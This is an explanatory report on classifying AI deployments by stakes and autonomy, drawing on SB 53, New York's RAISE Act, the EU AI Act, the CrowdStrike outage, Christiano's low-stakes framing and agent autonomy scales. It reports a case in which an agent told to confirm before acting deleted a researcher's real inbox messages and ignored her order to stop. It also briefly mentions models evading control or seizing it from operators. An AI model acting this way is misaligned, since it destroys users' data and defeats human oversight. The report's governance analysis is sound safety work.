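# Classifying AI applications by stakes and autonomy to judge their catastrophic risk

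## Applications, agents and what counts as a catastrophe

Classifying AI applications by stakes and autonomy is a method for deciding which uses of artificial intelligence need the strictest safeguards. A company or regulator rates each use by how much harm a failure could do and how much the system does without a person. These ratings, usually combined with a list of what the system can access, place the use in a risk class that determines its safeguards. Older safety fields use related methods. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point to nuclear power and aviation, where the leading practice is to estimate the likelihood and severity of each harm and sort harms by whether they are acceptable. They also argue that testing what an AI system can do is not enough to place it in a tier, because the threat depends on who uses the system and in what setting.

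### One model, two deployments

Suppose a shop and a software company both pay for access to the same AI model, the trained system that takes in text and produces text in reply. The shop uses the model in a chat window on its website to answer questions about opening hours and returns. The software company connects the model to its cloud account, gives it administrator credentials, and leaves it to find and repair server faults overnight.

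The chat window and the repair service are two applications, meaning products or internal tools that use a model for a stated purpose. A deployment is an application set up with particular users, tools, permissions and human oversight. The risk rating should apply to the deployment. If the shop later lets its chatbot issue refunds, the application keeps its name and looks the same to customers, but the deployment has changed and the old rating no longer holds.

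Tools are functions that the model can call to fetch outside information or change something outside the model, such as by running code, sending a message or moving money. Permissions are the accounts, data, tools and credentials that the system holds. The shop's chatbot might have one tool, a search of the returns policy, and permission to read only that page. The software company's system can start, reconfigure and delete servers.

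An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, so the second deployment is an agent and the first is, for now, a chatbot. Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the research in *Defining AI Agents* and found no standard definition. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent point out that people use "agent" for a system that merely calls a tool, one that pursues a goal over many steps and one that changes its behaviour over time. The word "agent" on a product page is therefore little help in judging risk, and somebody still has to check the system's permissions.

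An application's stakes are how bad the worst credible result of its failure or misuse would be, and whether anyone could undo it. If the chatbot misstates the returns policy, a customer is stuck with unwanted shoes, but the shop can refund the money. If the cloud agent deletes the wrong databases and the backups sit in the same account, the company may never recover its customers' records.

Autonomy is how far a system decides and acts without a person directing or checking each step. The chatbot works unchecked, as the agent does, because nobody at the shop reads its replies before customers do. However, the chatbot can only answer. Much of the difference between the two deployments comes from what each system can access, so many people who classify AI uses assess permissions separately.

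People who classify AI applications by stakes and autonomy disagree about which ones could cause a catastrophe. Some argue that most consumer and business uses cannot, because a bad output reaches few people, does limited damage and can be corrected. They would therefore reserve strict safeguards for the few uses close to weapons, power grids and similar systems. Others reply that this judges a product by its stated purpose. An agent with broad access can make an ordinary use dangerous, since a system that can repair a company's servers can generally also wipe them. Checking either claim requires a definition of how much harm counts as a catastrophe.

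### Where legislators have drawn the line

California's legislature put numbers on the word in September 2025, when Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law. The statute applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute in a public archive of AI laws, has the full definition of "catastrophic risk". It has five parts, and all of them must hold:

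1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. A frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damaged or lost property comes to more than $1 billion.
4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

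The legislature also excluded risks from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model (the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). It also excluded risks from combining the model with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

This definition already takes autonomy into account. Its provision on cyberattacks and crimes covers an attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human supervision. The provision on weapons assistance has no such condition, so a system that only answers questions could in principle fall under it. The 50-person and $1 billion thresholds set how large the harm must be, but the definition gives no minimum probability. The phrase "foreseeable and material" leaves open whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is enough.

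SB 53 is also aimed at a different party from the one that usually classifies applications. Its duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents fall on developers. The statute defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so when a software company switches on its own cloud agent, the developer that supplied the model has deployed it, not the software company.

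New York's legislature passed its own law on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and then rewrote it. The amended text has the same figures, kinds of conduct and exceptions as California's (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Morrison Foerster also found, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, that the two states use the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

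California and New York also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which can fall far below the threshold for a catastrophe. These include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

European legislators chose not to use a number. Their term is "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, reproduces the Act's definition. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or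 society as a whole. And it can spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the model. Developers who sign the code must always assess four such risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

Each signatory writes its own criteria for how much of these risks is acceptable, so any death toll or sum of money used as a threshold at this stage of the European system would come from a company.

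"Systemic" risk is broader than "catastrophic" risk in that harm to fundamental rights can qualify without deaths or property loss, but narrower in that the risk must stem from capabilities at the frontier. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting nevertheless assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

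The code's safety chapter covers models and leaves aside the systems that other companies build with them. Its list of sources of systemic risk still includes deployment conditions, such as a model's access to tools and critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight and the number of users. A developer can estimate these in general, but only the company that set up an agent knows them for a particular cloud account.

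### Why the number matters

The figures in SB 53 were a choice, and an earlier draft had different ones. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, that draft set the threshold at more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". Researchers sometimes set the threshold far higher. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses harm on the scale of several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Several million is tens of thousands of times the 50 people in SB 53. Engineers working to the US military's safety standard use "catastrophic" for much smaller accidents than either SB 53 or Chin does.

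The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 involved no AI agent, but it shows how much the choice matters. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent customers a defective update to its Falcon software, which has deep access to the Windows computers it protects. TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports that the outage halted airline services and disrupted healthcare organisations and government agencies. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft said the effects were so wide because CrowdStrike's customers include enterprises that run many critical services.

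Five days after the outage, the insurance firm Parametrix estimated the damage in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). It put the direct loss to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, more than five times California's $1 billion threshold. About 125 companies bore that loss. Healthcare companies lost $1.938 billion and banks $1.149 billion, so either sector alone would have crossed the threshold. The six airlines in the group lost roughly $860 million, which is below it.

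Parametrix produced the estimate quickly and sells insurance against outages, so the figure deserves some suspicion. Even if the firm overstated the loss fivefold, the total would still be above $1 billion. The estimate also leaves out all smaller companies, public bodies and everyone outside the United States, so the true cost was probably higher.

The event falls closer to the threshold when only insured losses are counted. Parametrix expected insurers to cover 10% to 20% of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube put insured losses between $400 million and $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. These estimates leave it unclear whether the event was a catastrophe by that measure.

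The kind of loss also matters. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes the $5.4 billion as lost revenue and increased expenses. SB 53 counts damage to, or loss of, tangible or intangible "property", and a day of cancelled flights may not be a loss of property. The draft's phrase, "rights in money or property", seems somewhat closer to lost income, though a court might disagree.

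The table sets the outage, judged by size alone, beside an imaginary accident that kills 60 people and does little damage to property.

| Definition | Accident that kills 60 people | CrowdStrike outage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, as enacted | Over the line | Over, if lost revenue counts as property |
| SB 53, earlier draft | Under | Over, if lost revenue counts as rights in money |
| EU "systemic risk" | No figure to apply | No figure to apply |
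| Chin | Far under | Far under, unless it counts as severe global disruption |

The CrowdStrike outage was not a catastrophe under SB 53's full legal test, regardless of its cost, because it involved no frontier model and none of the conduct the statute lists. If an AI agent with CrowdStrike's release credentials had sent out the same faulty file by mistake, without trying to attack anyone or escape control, airlines and hospitals would have suffered the same losses. The case would still be hard to fit under the statute, because an honest error is neither weapons assistance nor, on most readings, a cyberattack or a crime.

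That gap is defensible in a law about frontier developers, who can hardly answer for every customer's bad software releases, but not in a company's classification of its own deployments. The company can use the law's two thresholds, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, and drop the list of conduct. It should also state whether damage includes lost revenue, because that determines whether the CrowdStrike case qualifies.

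By those thresholds, the outage counts against the view that business software is nearly always safe. A routine product, in a category that nobody associates with mass harm, plausibly caused more than $1 billion in losses within days because it had deep access to many important machines at once. It is only one case, though, and Microsoft called incidents of this size infrequent. Anyone who reserves "catastrophe" for mass death can also fairly reply that a billion dollars spread over 125 very large companies is a costly but temporary setback. Some of the disagreement about ordinary AI uses comes from this disagreement about the threshold. If it is several million deaths, hardly any business deployment qualifies by itself, but if it is $1 billion, a company has to examine which systems each deployment can reach.

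### High-risk and catastrophic

A second confusion comes from the phrase "high risk", which much of AI regulation uses for decisions that can seriously harm an individual. If a bank's model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may lose a house or a business and may never learn why. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use because of this kind of harm, but an error on one loan application could not plausibly kill 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property.

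Many legislators have been concerned with harms of the first kind. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* reports that most US state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and presents RAISE as an exception. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise contrasts SB 53's purpose with more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

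Repeating one kind of harm does not automatically turn it into the other. If the bank wrongly refuses 100,000 people over several years and each loses $11,000 as a result, the total is $1.1 billion. That exceeds California's figure, but the losses come from 100,000 separate decisions, and the definition requires a single incident. (The legislature did not define "single incident", so a lawyer might argue that refusals caused by one faulty software update count as one.) The distinction also makes practical sense because wrong refusals happen one at a time. An auditor who spots the pattern in the first year can stop the rest and compensate the people already hurt, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had no such time to notice the problem.

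None of this makes the refusals less wrong, but they call for different safeguards: a right to an explanation, an appeal to a human, and tests for discrimination. Limits on what a system can delete would not help a refused applicant.

The EU AI Act uses "high-risk" for AI systems with particular uses and "systemic risk" for general-purpose models. A loan-scoring tool can therefore be high-risk even if the small model inside it carries no systemic risk. A shop's chatbot can run on one of the world's most powerful models, which carries systemic risk under the Act, even if it only answers questions about shoes. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* covers cases where one company provides the model and another builds a high-risk system on it.

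People who treat the labels as one scale can make two opposite mistakes. One is to take "high-risk" to mean "potentially catastrophic", count every recruitment filter and credit model as a threat to public safety, and conclude that catastrophic uses are everywhere. The other, which is harder to notice, is to assume that a system rated low-risk can't cause a catastrophe. The software company's cloud agent makes no decisions about individuals, such as refusing loans, ranking job applicants or marking exams. Someone could therefore answer a questionnaire about effects on individuals truthfully and rate the agent low-risk, without checking what its administrator credentials allow it to delete.

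## Rating the stakes of a use

One way to rate stakes is with a questionnaire about effects on individuals. The European Union and the US government instead start from a list of sensitive fields and purposes, such as hiring, policing and power supply. A company can also start from its own deployment and work out the worst thing that could credibly happen there. Checking a list is quick, and two people will usually agree on the result. Working out the worst case takes longer and depends on how well the assessor knows the system, but unlike checking a list, it gives an idea of how large a single accident could get.

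### Rating by a list of sensitive fields

The EU's AI Act has four tiers of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page illustrates with examples. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since December 2026, apps that generate fake nude images of people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements on accuracy, risk assessment and human oversight. Some of the remaining systems are subject only to transparency requirements, and the Act doesn't regulate the rest.

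A system can become high-risk through product safety law or through a list called Annex III. Product safety law applies if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess that product before sale. The Commission gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. Annex III covers particular uses in eight areas:

- biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance by their faces
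- critical infrastructure, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity
- education, such as scoring exams
- employment, such as filtering job applications
- essential services, such as credit scoring and the dispatch of emergency crews
- law enforcement, such as assessing whether someone will reoffend
- migration and border control, such as helping officials examine visa applications
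- justice and elections, such as assisting judges

Only the uses that the Act names within each area count. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose its provider (roughly, the company that puts it on the market) intends for it. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, because the reviewer does not change its purpose. This is a good rule for stakes ratings in general, since human checks belong in the separate rating for autonomy.

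A provider can still exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* page has the four grounds in Article 6(3), any one of which is enough:

1. The system performs a narrow procedural task. Sorting university applications by level of study qualifies, but ranking them by quality does not.
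2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by flagging contradictions in a finished report.
3. It detects patterns in past human decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent grading, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need.

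The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things like their work performance, health or reliability. It also doesn't cover one part of a larger system whose combined output shapes a decision. The Commission applies this to AI agents too, so a company can't exempt a hiring agent by splitting it into modules that each look harmless.

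The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them with an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the Annex III rules and August 2, 2028 for the rules on AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that companies would follow. Many systems will stay exempt for longer because, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the rules cover high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 only if their design changes significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make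 theirs comply.

The US government has a shorter test for its own agencies. It comes from memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House. In OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

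- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including high-value property and classified information

As in the EU, human oversight does not take a use out of the high-impact category. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure and pre-employment screening for federal jobs. An official can rebut the presumption in writing, and the agency generally has to publish a summary of the reasons. For high-impact uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and provide a way to appeal. Small, short pilots are exempt from these safeguards, and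 an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual safeguards for other uses.

An earlier memo under President Biden separated "rights-impacting" from "safety-impacting" AI, but M-25-21 merged the two categories, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out. The merger simplifies the paperwork but makes catastrophic risk harder to judge, because the old labels at least showed which kind of harm an agency had in mind.

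Lists let a provider look up its duties before it builds anything, and the answer should be the same in every EU member state. They also protect people whose losses are too small to count as catastrophes, such as an applicant whom a biased model rejects.

However, a list contains only the dangers that people foresaw, and Annex III describes them by purpose. In the European Commission's draft, a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud data centre is high-risk, while tools that optimise a network or manage trouble tickets are not. Software used solely for cybersecurity also falls outside the infrastructure category. The cloud agent with administrator credentials looks much more like the excluded tools than the fire alarm system. An AI-based version of Falcon, the security software behind the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, would probably be excluded too.

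### Tracing the worst credible outcome

To trace an outcome, the assessor picks one concrete event and follows it to its end. An outcome is credible if the assessor can describe every step from the system's action to the harm, and each step could happen in the current deployment. It does not have to be likely. A war started by a chatbot that handles product returns doesn't count, because nobody can describe the steps that would lead to it.

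The assessor works through six questions:

1. What is the most damaging thing the system could do, or lead someone else to do? The answer should be an action, such as deleting, paying, opening or recommending. It should allow for an outsider who takes control of the system as well as for honest errors.
2. Who or what would the action affect? This includes people who never use the product, such as the patients of a hospital whose servers go down.
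3. How many would one incident affect? The count covers everything that the same error would reach before anyone stopped it.
4. How fast would the harm arrive?
5. Could anyone undo it? A backup counts only if the system cannot reach it and somebody has tested restoring from it.
6. Who would notice, and would they still have time to act? The answer should name a person or an alarm.

The assessor has to read the answers together. If the damage is complete in ten minutes and the alarm takes an hour to reach an engineer, the alarm does not lower the rating. If an error affects many people but slowly, and staff can reverse it, the stakes may be moderate. If nobody knows an answer, the assessor should assume the worse one until somebody checks. Tracing a second and a third event also helps, because the failure that costs the most money may not be the one that kills the most people.

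The question about undoing harm is the easiest to answer too generously, because most organisations have some kind of fallback. The Commission's draft tells providers of infrastructure software to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. That is reasonable, but the draft's examples show how much can depend on this judgement. It treats detecting worn parts as a safety function if skipping maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. Yet it leaves a maintenance-prediction tool for roads off the high-risk list because the tool is only one precaution among several. That exclusion is sound only if the other precautions work when the tool fails. The road crew's own inspections can't serve as a fallback if the crew has stopped doing them because the tool seems reliable.

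### Where frequent correction is enough

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people want), calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, we care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. This definition shows why reversibility and timely detection matter so much. Christiano wanted to isolate a research problem, but the definition also works for rating products.

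Formally, suppose a system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ (rho) be the largest loss that any single decision can cause if the system behaves well from then on. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before developers can retrain the system on what has happened. Christiano's goal is for the system's total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned system, to grow no faster than ρk√T, where ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it. The limit on the average shortfall per decision is then proportional to ρk/√T, so it falls to a tenth after a hundred times as many decisions.

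Suppose, using invented figures, that the shop's chatbot answers 200 questions a day, staff correct it once a week, and a wrong answer costs at most $60. Then k is 1,400 and ρk is $84,000, which the shop would lose only if every answer that week were wrong and cost the full $60. Now suppose the software company's cloud agent could cause a $50 million loss by deleting customer records. Even if engineers reviewed and corrected the agent after every action, so that k was 1, ρk would still be $50 million, because faster correction reduces k but not ρ.

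Frequent correction works for the chatbot because its mistakes do little harm and developers can use them to improve it. If customers start asking about a new product, the chatbot might answer badly for a week until the developers train it on those questions, which nobody had to foresee. This requires people who can tell a good answer from a bad one, and a system that cannot quickly corrupt its own training or seize control from its operators. The mathematical guarantee also holds only for simpler models whose error function is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks do not meet that condition, though Christiano gives informal reasons to expect similar behaviour from them.

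The argument fails when a single error is irreversible. Replacing the agent with a better one the next morning does not restore the lost customer records, and if the loss closes the company, there are no later decisions to average it over. The bound is then uninformative, because ρk is as large as everything the company had to lose.

Christiano also warns that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision is low-stakes, because things can deteriorate in thousands of tiny steps, each of which people fail to understand. An assessor should therefore ask whether people would notice both slow and sudden harms.

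### A hiring tool and a water utility's valves

Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to score 20,000 job applications a year and sends the five best for each vacancy to a recruiter. Suppose also that a water utility serving 200,000 people uses software that opens and closes its valves to save on pumping costs.

The hiring tool is clearly on the lists. The European Commission gives almost the same tool as an example of a high-risk system. The tool remains high-risk even if recruiters can override its scores, because the scores are the main input to their decision. The provider could claim an exemption if the tool only converted CVs into a common format. A US federal agency that used the scoring tool to hire staff would have to presume it was high-impact.

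The valve software is harder to rate. McCann FitzGerald calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway". Under the Commission's draft, software for a water utility is high-risk only if it is a safety component and an EU country has formally identified the utility as a critical entity. A pressure sensor in a monitoring system qualifies as a safety component, but software that only optimises cost or efficiency does not.

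Under the July 2026 amendment, software used solely for performance optimisation has no safety function. DLA Piper, a law firm, explains that such software still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. Valve software that could contaminate drinking water should therefore qualify, however its vendor describes it. But the draft keeps the software off the list if the government has not identified the utility as critical, even though the utility's customers face the same risk.

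Tracing the worst outcome separates the two systems much more sharply.

| Question | Hiring tool | Valve software |
|---|---|---|
| Worst action | Scores one group, such as disabled applicants, far too low | Moves large valves at the wrong moment, so that mains burst or lose pressure |
| Who is affected | Applicants | Households, hospitals and fire crews |
| How many | Up to 20,000 a year, through separate decisions | Up to 200,000 at once |
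| How fast | Weeks or months | Minutes or hours |
| Can anyone undo it? | Partly: the employer can reconsider or compensate people, but the jobs are gone | Crews can repair pipes, but nobody can reverse a death |
| Who would notice? | Perhaps nobody before an audit | The control room, if its sensors do not depend on the software |

The valve outcome is credible because engineers can describe each step, whereas no comparable sequence of steps leads from a biased CV score to a catastrophe. A valve that closes too quickly sends a pressure surge along the pipe, which can burst it. When pressure drops, dirty water can seep in through leaks and reach people's taps before anyone warns them. More than 50 serious illnesses among 200,000 people would cross the threshold in California's law.

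The hiring tool is worse in one respect, because its harm is harder to notice than a burst main. Rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down, so the bias could continue for years. The employer therefore needs the same safeguards as the bank that refuses loans.

The utility can lower the stakes by changing the equipment. A mechanical stop that prevents large valves from closing quickly makes the worst outcome less severe, if the software cannot override it. Requiring an operator to approve each valve movement makes that outcome less likely but no less severe, so this requirement belongs in the autonomy rating.

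The lists put both systems in the same class at best. At worst, they rate the hiring tool high and leave out the valves.

### How stakes ratings go wrong

Assessors often rate the industry or product type instead of the action. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common uses that US agencies may report in bulk, including scheduling meetings, booking travel, and managing or implementing "security controls for information systems". That last use could cover both a tool that only sorts alerts for an analyst and one that can lock every employee out of a department's network. Agencies must still report any high-impact use individually, but an official who ticks the box for security controls does not have to describe what the software can do.

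The same mistake can hide a risk when a product's name sounds harmless. The Commission's draft classes a translation tool as high-risk where a transport control centre depends on it to talk to drivers, though most people would call such a tool office software.

This error is easy to spot in the written reasons for a rating, which name a sector or type of product but don't describe what the system does. Another sign is a rating that stays the same after the system gets a new tool.

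Another error is to rate a use by its typical failure. Suppose a system takes a million actions a year and loses an average of $5 per action. The $5 million total could come from a million small losses or from a single $5 million disaster. Averages are the right measure only in Christiano's low-stakes setting, and the rating is supposed to establish whether a deployment belongs in that setting.

A low rating is a sign of this error when the rater bases it on accuracy figures, complaint counts or a clean record and describes no specific event. A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a disaster with a one-in-thirty chance of happening each year still has about a 90% chance of not happening in three years.

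Owners also have reasons to rate their systems low, because a high rating brings cost and delay. European law lets them make some of these judgments themselves. Freshfields, another law firm, describes Article 6(3) as letting providers "self-declare" that a listed system is not high-risk. The European Union's 2026 amendment also lets the provider determine whether a system's intended purpose includes a safety function. However, a provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can also fine companies that misclassify a system to avoid the rules.

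In the US government, the same chief AI officer has to promote the use of AI, oversee the rating process and decide on waivers. OMB requires an independent review by someone in the agency who did not help develop the system, but this is one of the safeguards for high-impact uses, so a use that an official wrongly rates low may never be reviewed. If officials or companies did rate their systems too low, the mistake could easily go unnoticed, though this doesn't prove that they do.

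A few signs suggest that an owner has understated the risk of a use. The sales brochure may describe automatic valve control while the risk form describes "decision support". Ratings may cluster just below the level that triggers extra duties, or nobody outside the project may have signed the form. A company can reduce the problem by having someone else describe the worst credible outcome before the software's owner proposes a rating. At the water utility, this should be a control-room engineer, who would have to deal with the burst main.

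## Rating how much an AI system does without a person

An AI system's autonomy rating is lower when people check its work, for example when an operator approves each valve movement at the water utility. The rating should reflect what people actually check, which is often much less than the settings suggest.

### From undersea robots to email assistants

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) describes ten levels of automation, based on how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 10 the computer does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. Most AI agents fall in between. At level 5 the computer acts only if a human approves. At level 6 it gives the human time to stop it, so the action goes ahead if the human is asleep. At level 7 it acts and then reports.

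The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades cars' automation from 0 to 5, a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). At level 2, the car automates several functions together, such as steering and acceleration, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3, it drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At level 4, it needs no driver under certain conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. A car can therefore be at level 4 on some city streets and at a lower level elsewhere.

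*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what is left for the user to do. Suppose a shop owner connects an AI assistant to the shop's email account and asks it to deal with 300 unanswered messages. The assistant has permission to read, send and delete email at every level, and only the owner's role changes.

| Level | Owner's role | What the assistant does | What the owner does |
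|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Drafts a reply when the owner asks for one | Plans the work and sends every message |
| 2 | Collaborator | Answers delivery questions while the owner handles complaints | Shares the planning, edits drafts and can take over any conversation |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, but asks how generous to be with late returns | Gives preferences and requests changes |
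| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or wants to do something consequential, such as deleting a customer's messages | Approves or refuses, and can choose in advance which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Answers, files and deletes messages without asking | Reads the activity log and can switch the assistant off |

Unlike a consultant, who has to contribute some knowledge, an approver can click "yes" every time. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem at level 4.

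The roles are also harder to apply than they look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried them when piloting a survey of software developers. Participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. An assessor who uses the roles should write down what the person does, because people may mean different things by "level 3".

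### Autonomy as a design choice

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one can run unattended if its job is simple. They also separate autonomy from access to tools, since an agent with only a calculator might process figures all day without supervision and one with dozens of tools might constantly stop for feedback.

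If they are right, a company can lower a deployment's autonomy without replacing the model. The shop's owner could move the email assistant from level 5 to level 4 by requiring approval for consequential actions such as deletions. This works only if something other than the model enforces the requirement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. She had asked for level 4 but had less control than at level 5, which includes an off switch. An email system that blocked deletions until she approved them would not depend on the agent following instructions.

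Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to tell others which level a developer has chosen. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent stays at or below that level. An outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would then run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it added a tool or moved the agent to a new environment.

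Certificates would help companies that combine agents from several developers know which agents stop to ask. But users can change an agent's level of autonomy after the sale. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (text instructions that control a computer). Unless a certificate ruled out those options, it would describe the agent the developer tested, which may behave quite differently from the one in use.

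### What a single scale leaves out

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate agents on four dimensions, each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, on a scale adapted from the one for cars. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity rises as an agent has to divide a goal into parts and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They applied the scheme to four systems that are now old but still make the point:

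| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, but the worst AlphaGo could do was lose a game, whereas Claude could control a web browser and send commands to other software. An assessor who used only the autonomy scale would give both systems the same safeguards.

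Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale divides environments into simulated, mediated and physical, where "mediated" means that the agent affects the world only through people. The software company's cloud agent fits none of these, because it can delete customer databases without going through a person or moving a physical object. They present the scale as initial guidance and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve it. A stakes rating already covers those three, and a list of permissions shows what the agent can reach, so an assessor who has both doesn't need a separate efficacy score.

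Goal complexity also matters because people find it harder to tell whether a particular step is sensible as an agent's plans get longer and involve more trade-offs. A business owner can easily judge an agent's reply about opening hours, but judging step 40 of a database migration may require understanding the other 39 steps.

### Finding out the level

An assessor can rate an agent's autonomy by reading the code that runs it, testing it, or measuring how people use it. These methods can produce different ratings for the same agent.

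Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read orchestration code, the software that passes information between a model, its tools and its users. They score five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two of these concern impact: what actions the system can take and in what environment. The other three concern oversight:

- whether the agents' interactions follow a fixed sequence
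- how often the agents must consult a person
- whether anyone can see what the system is doing

Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. AutoGen's human input setting can be "always", "never" or "terminate", which means the agent consults a person only about when to stop. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score for human involvement. Eight got the highest score for actions, meaning they could run arbitrary code.

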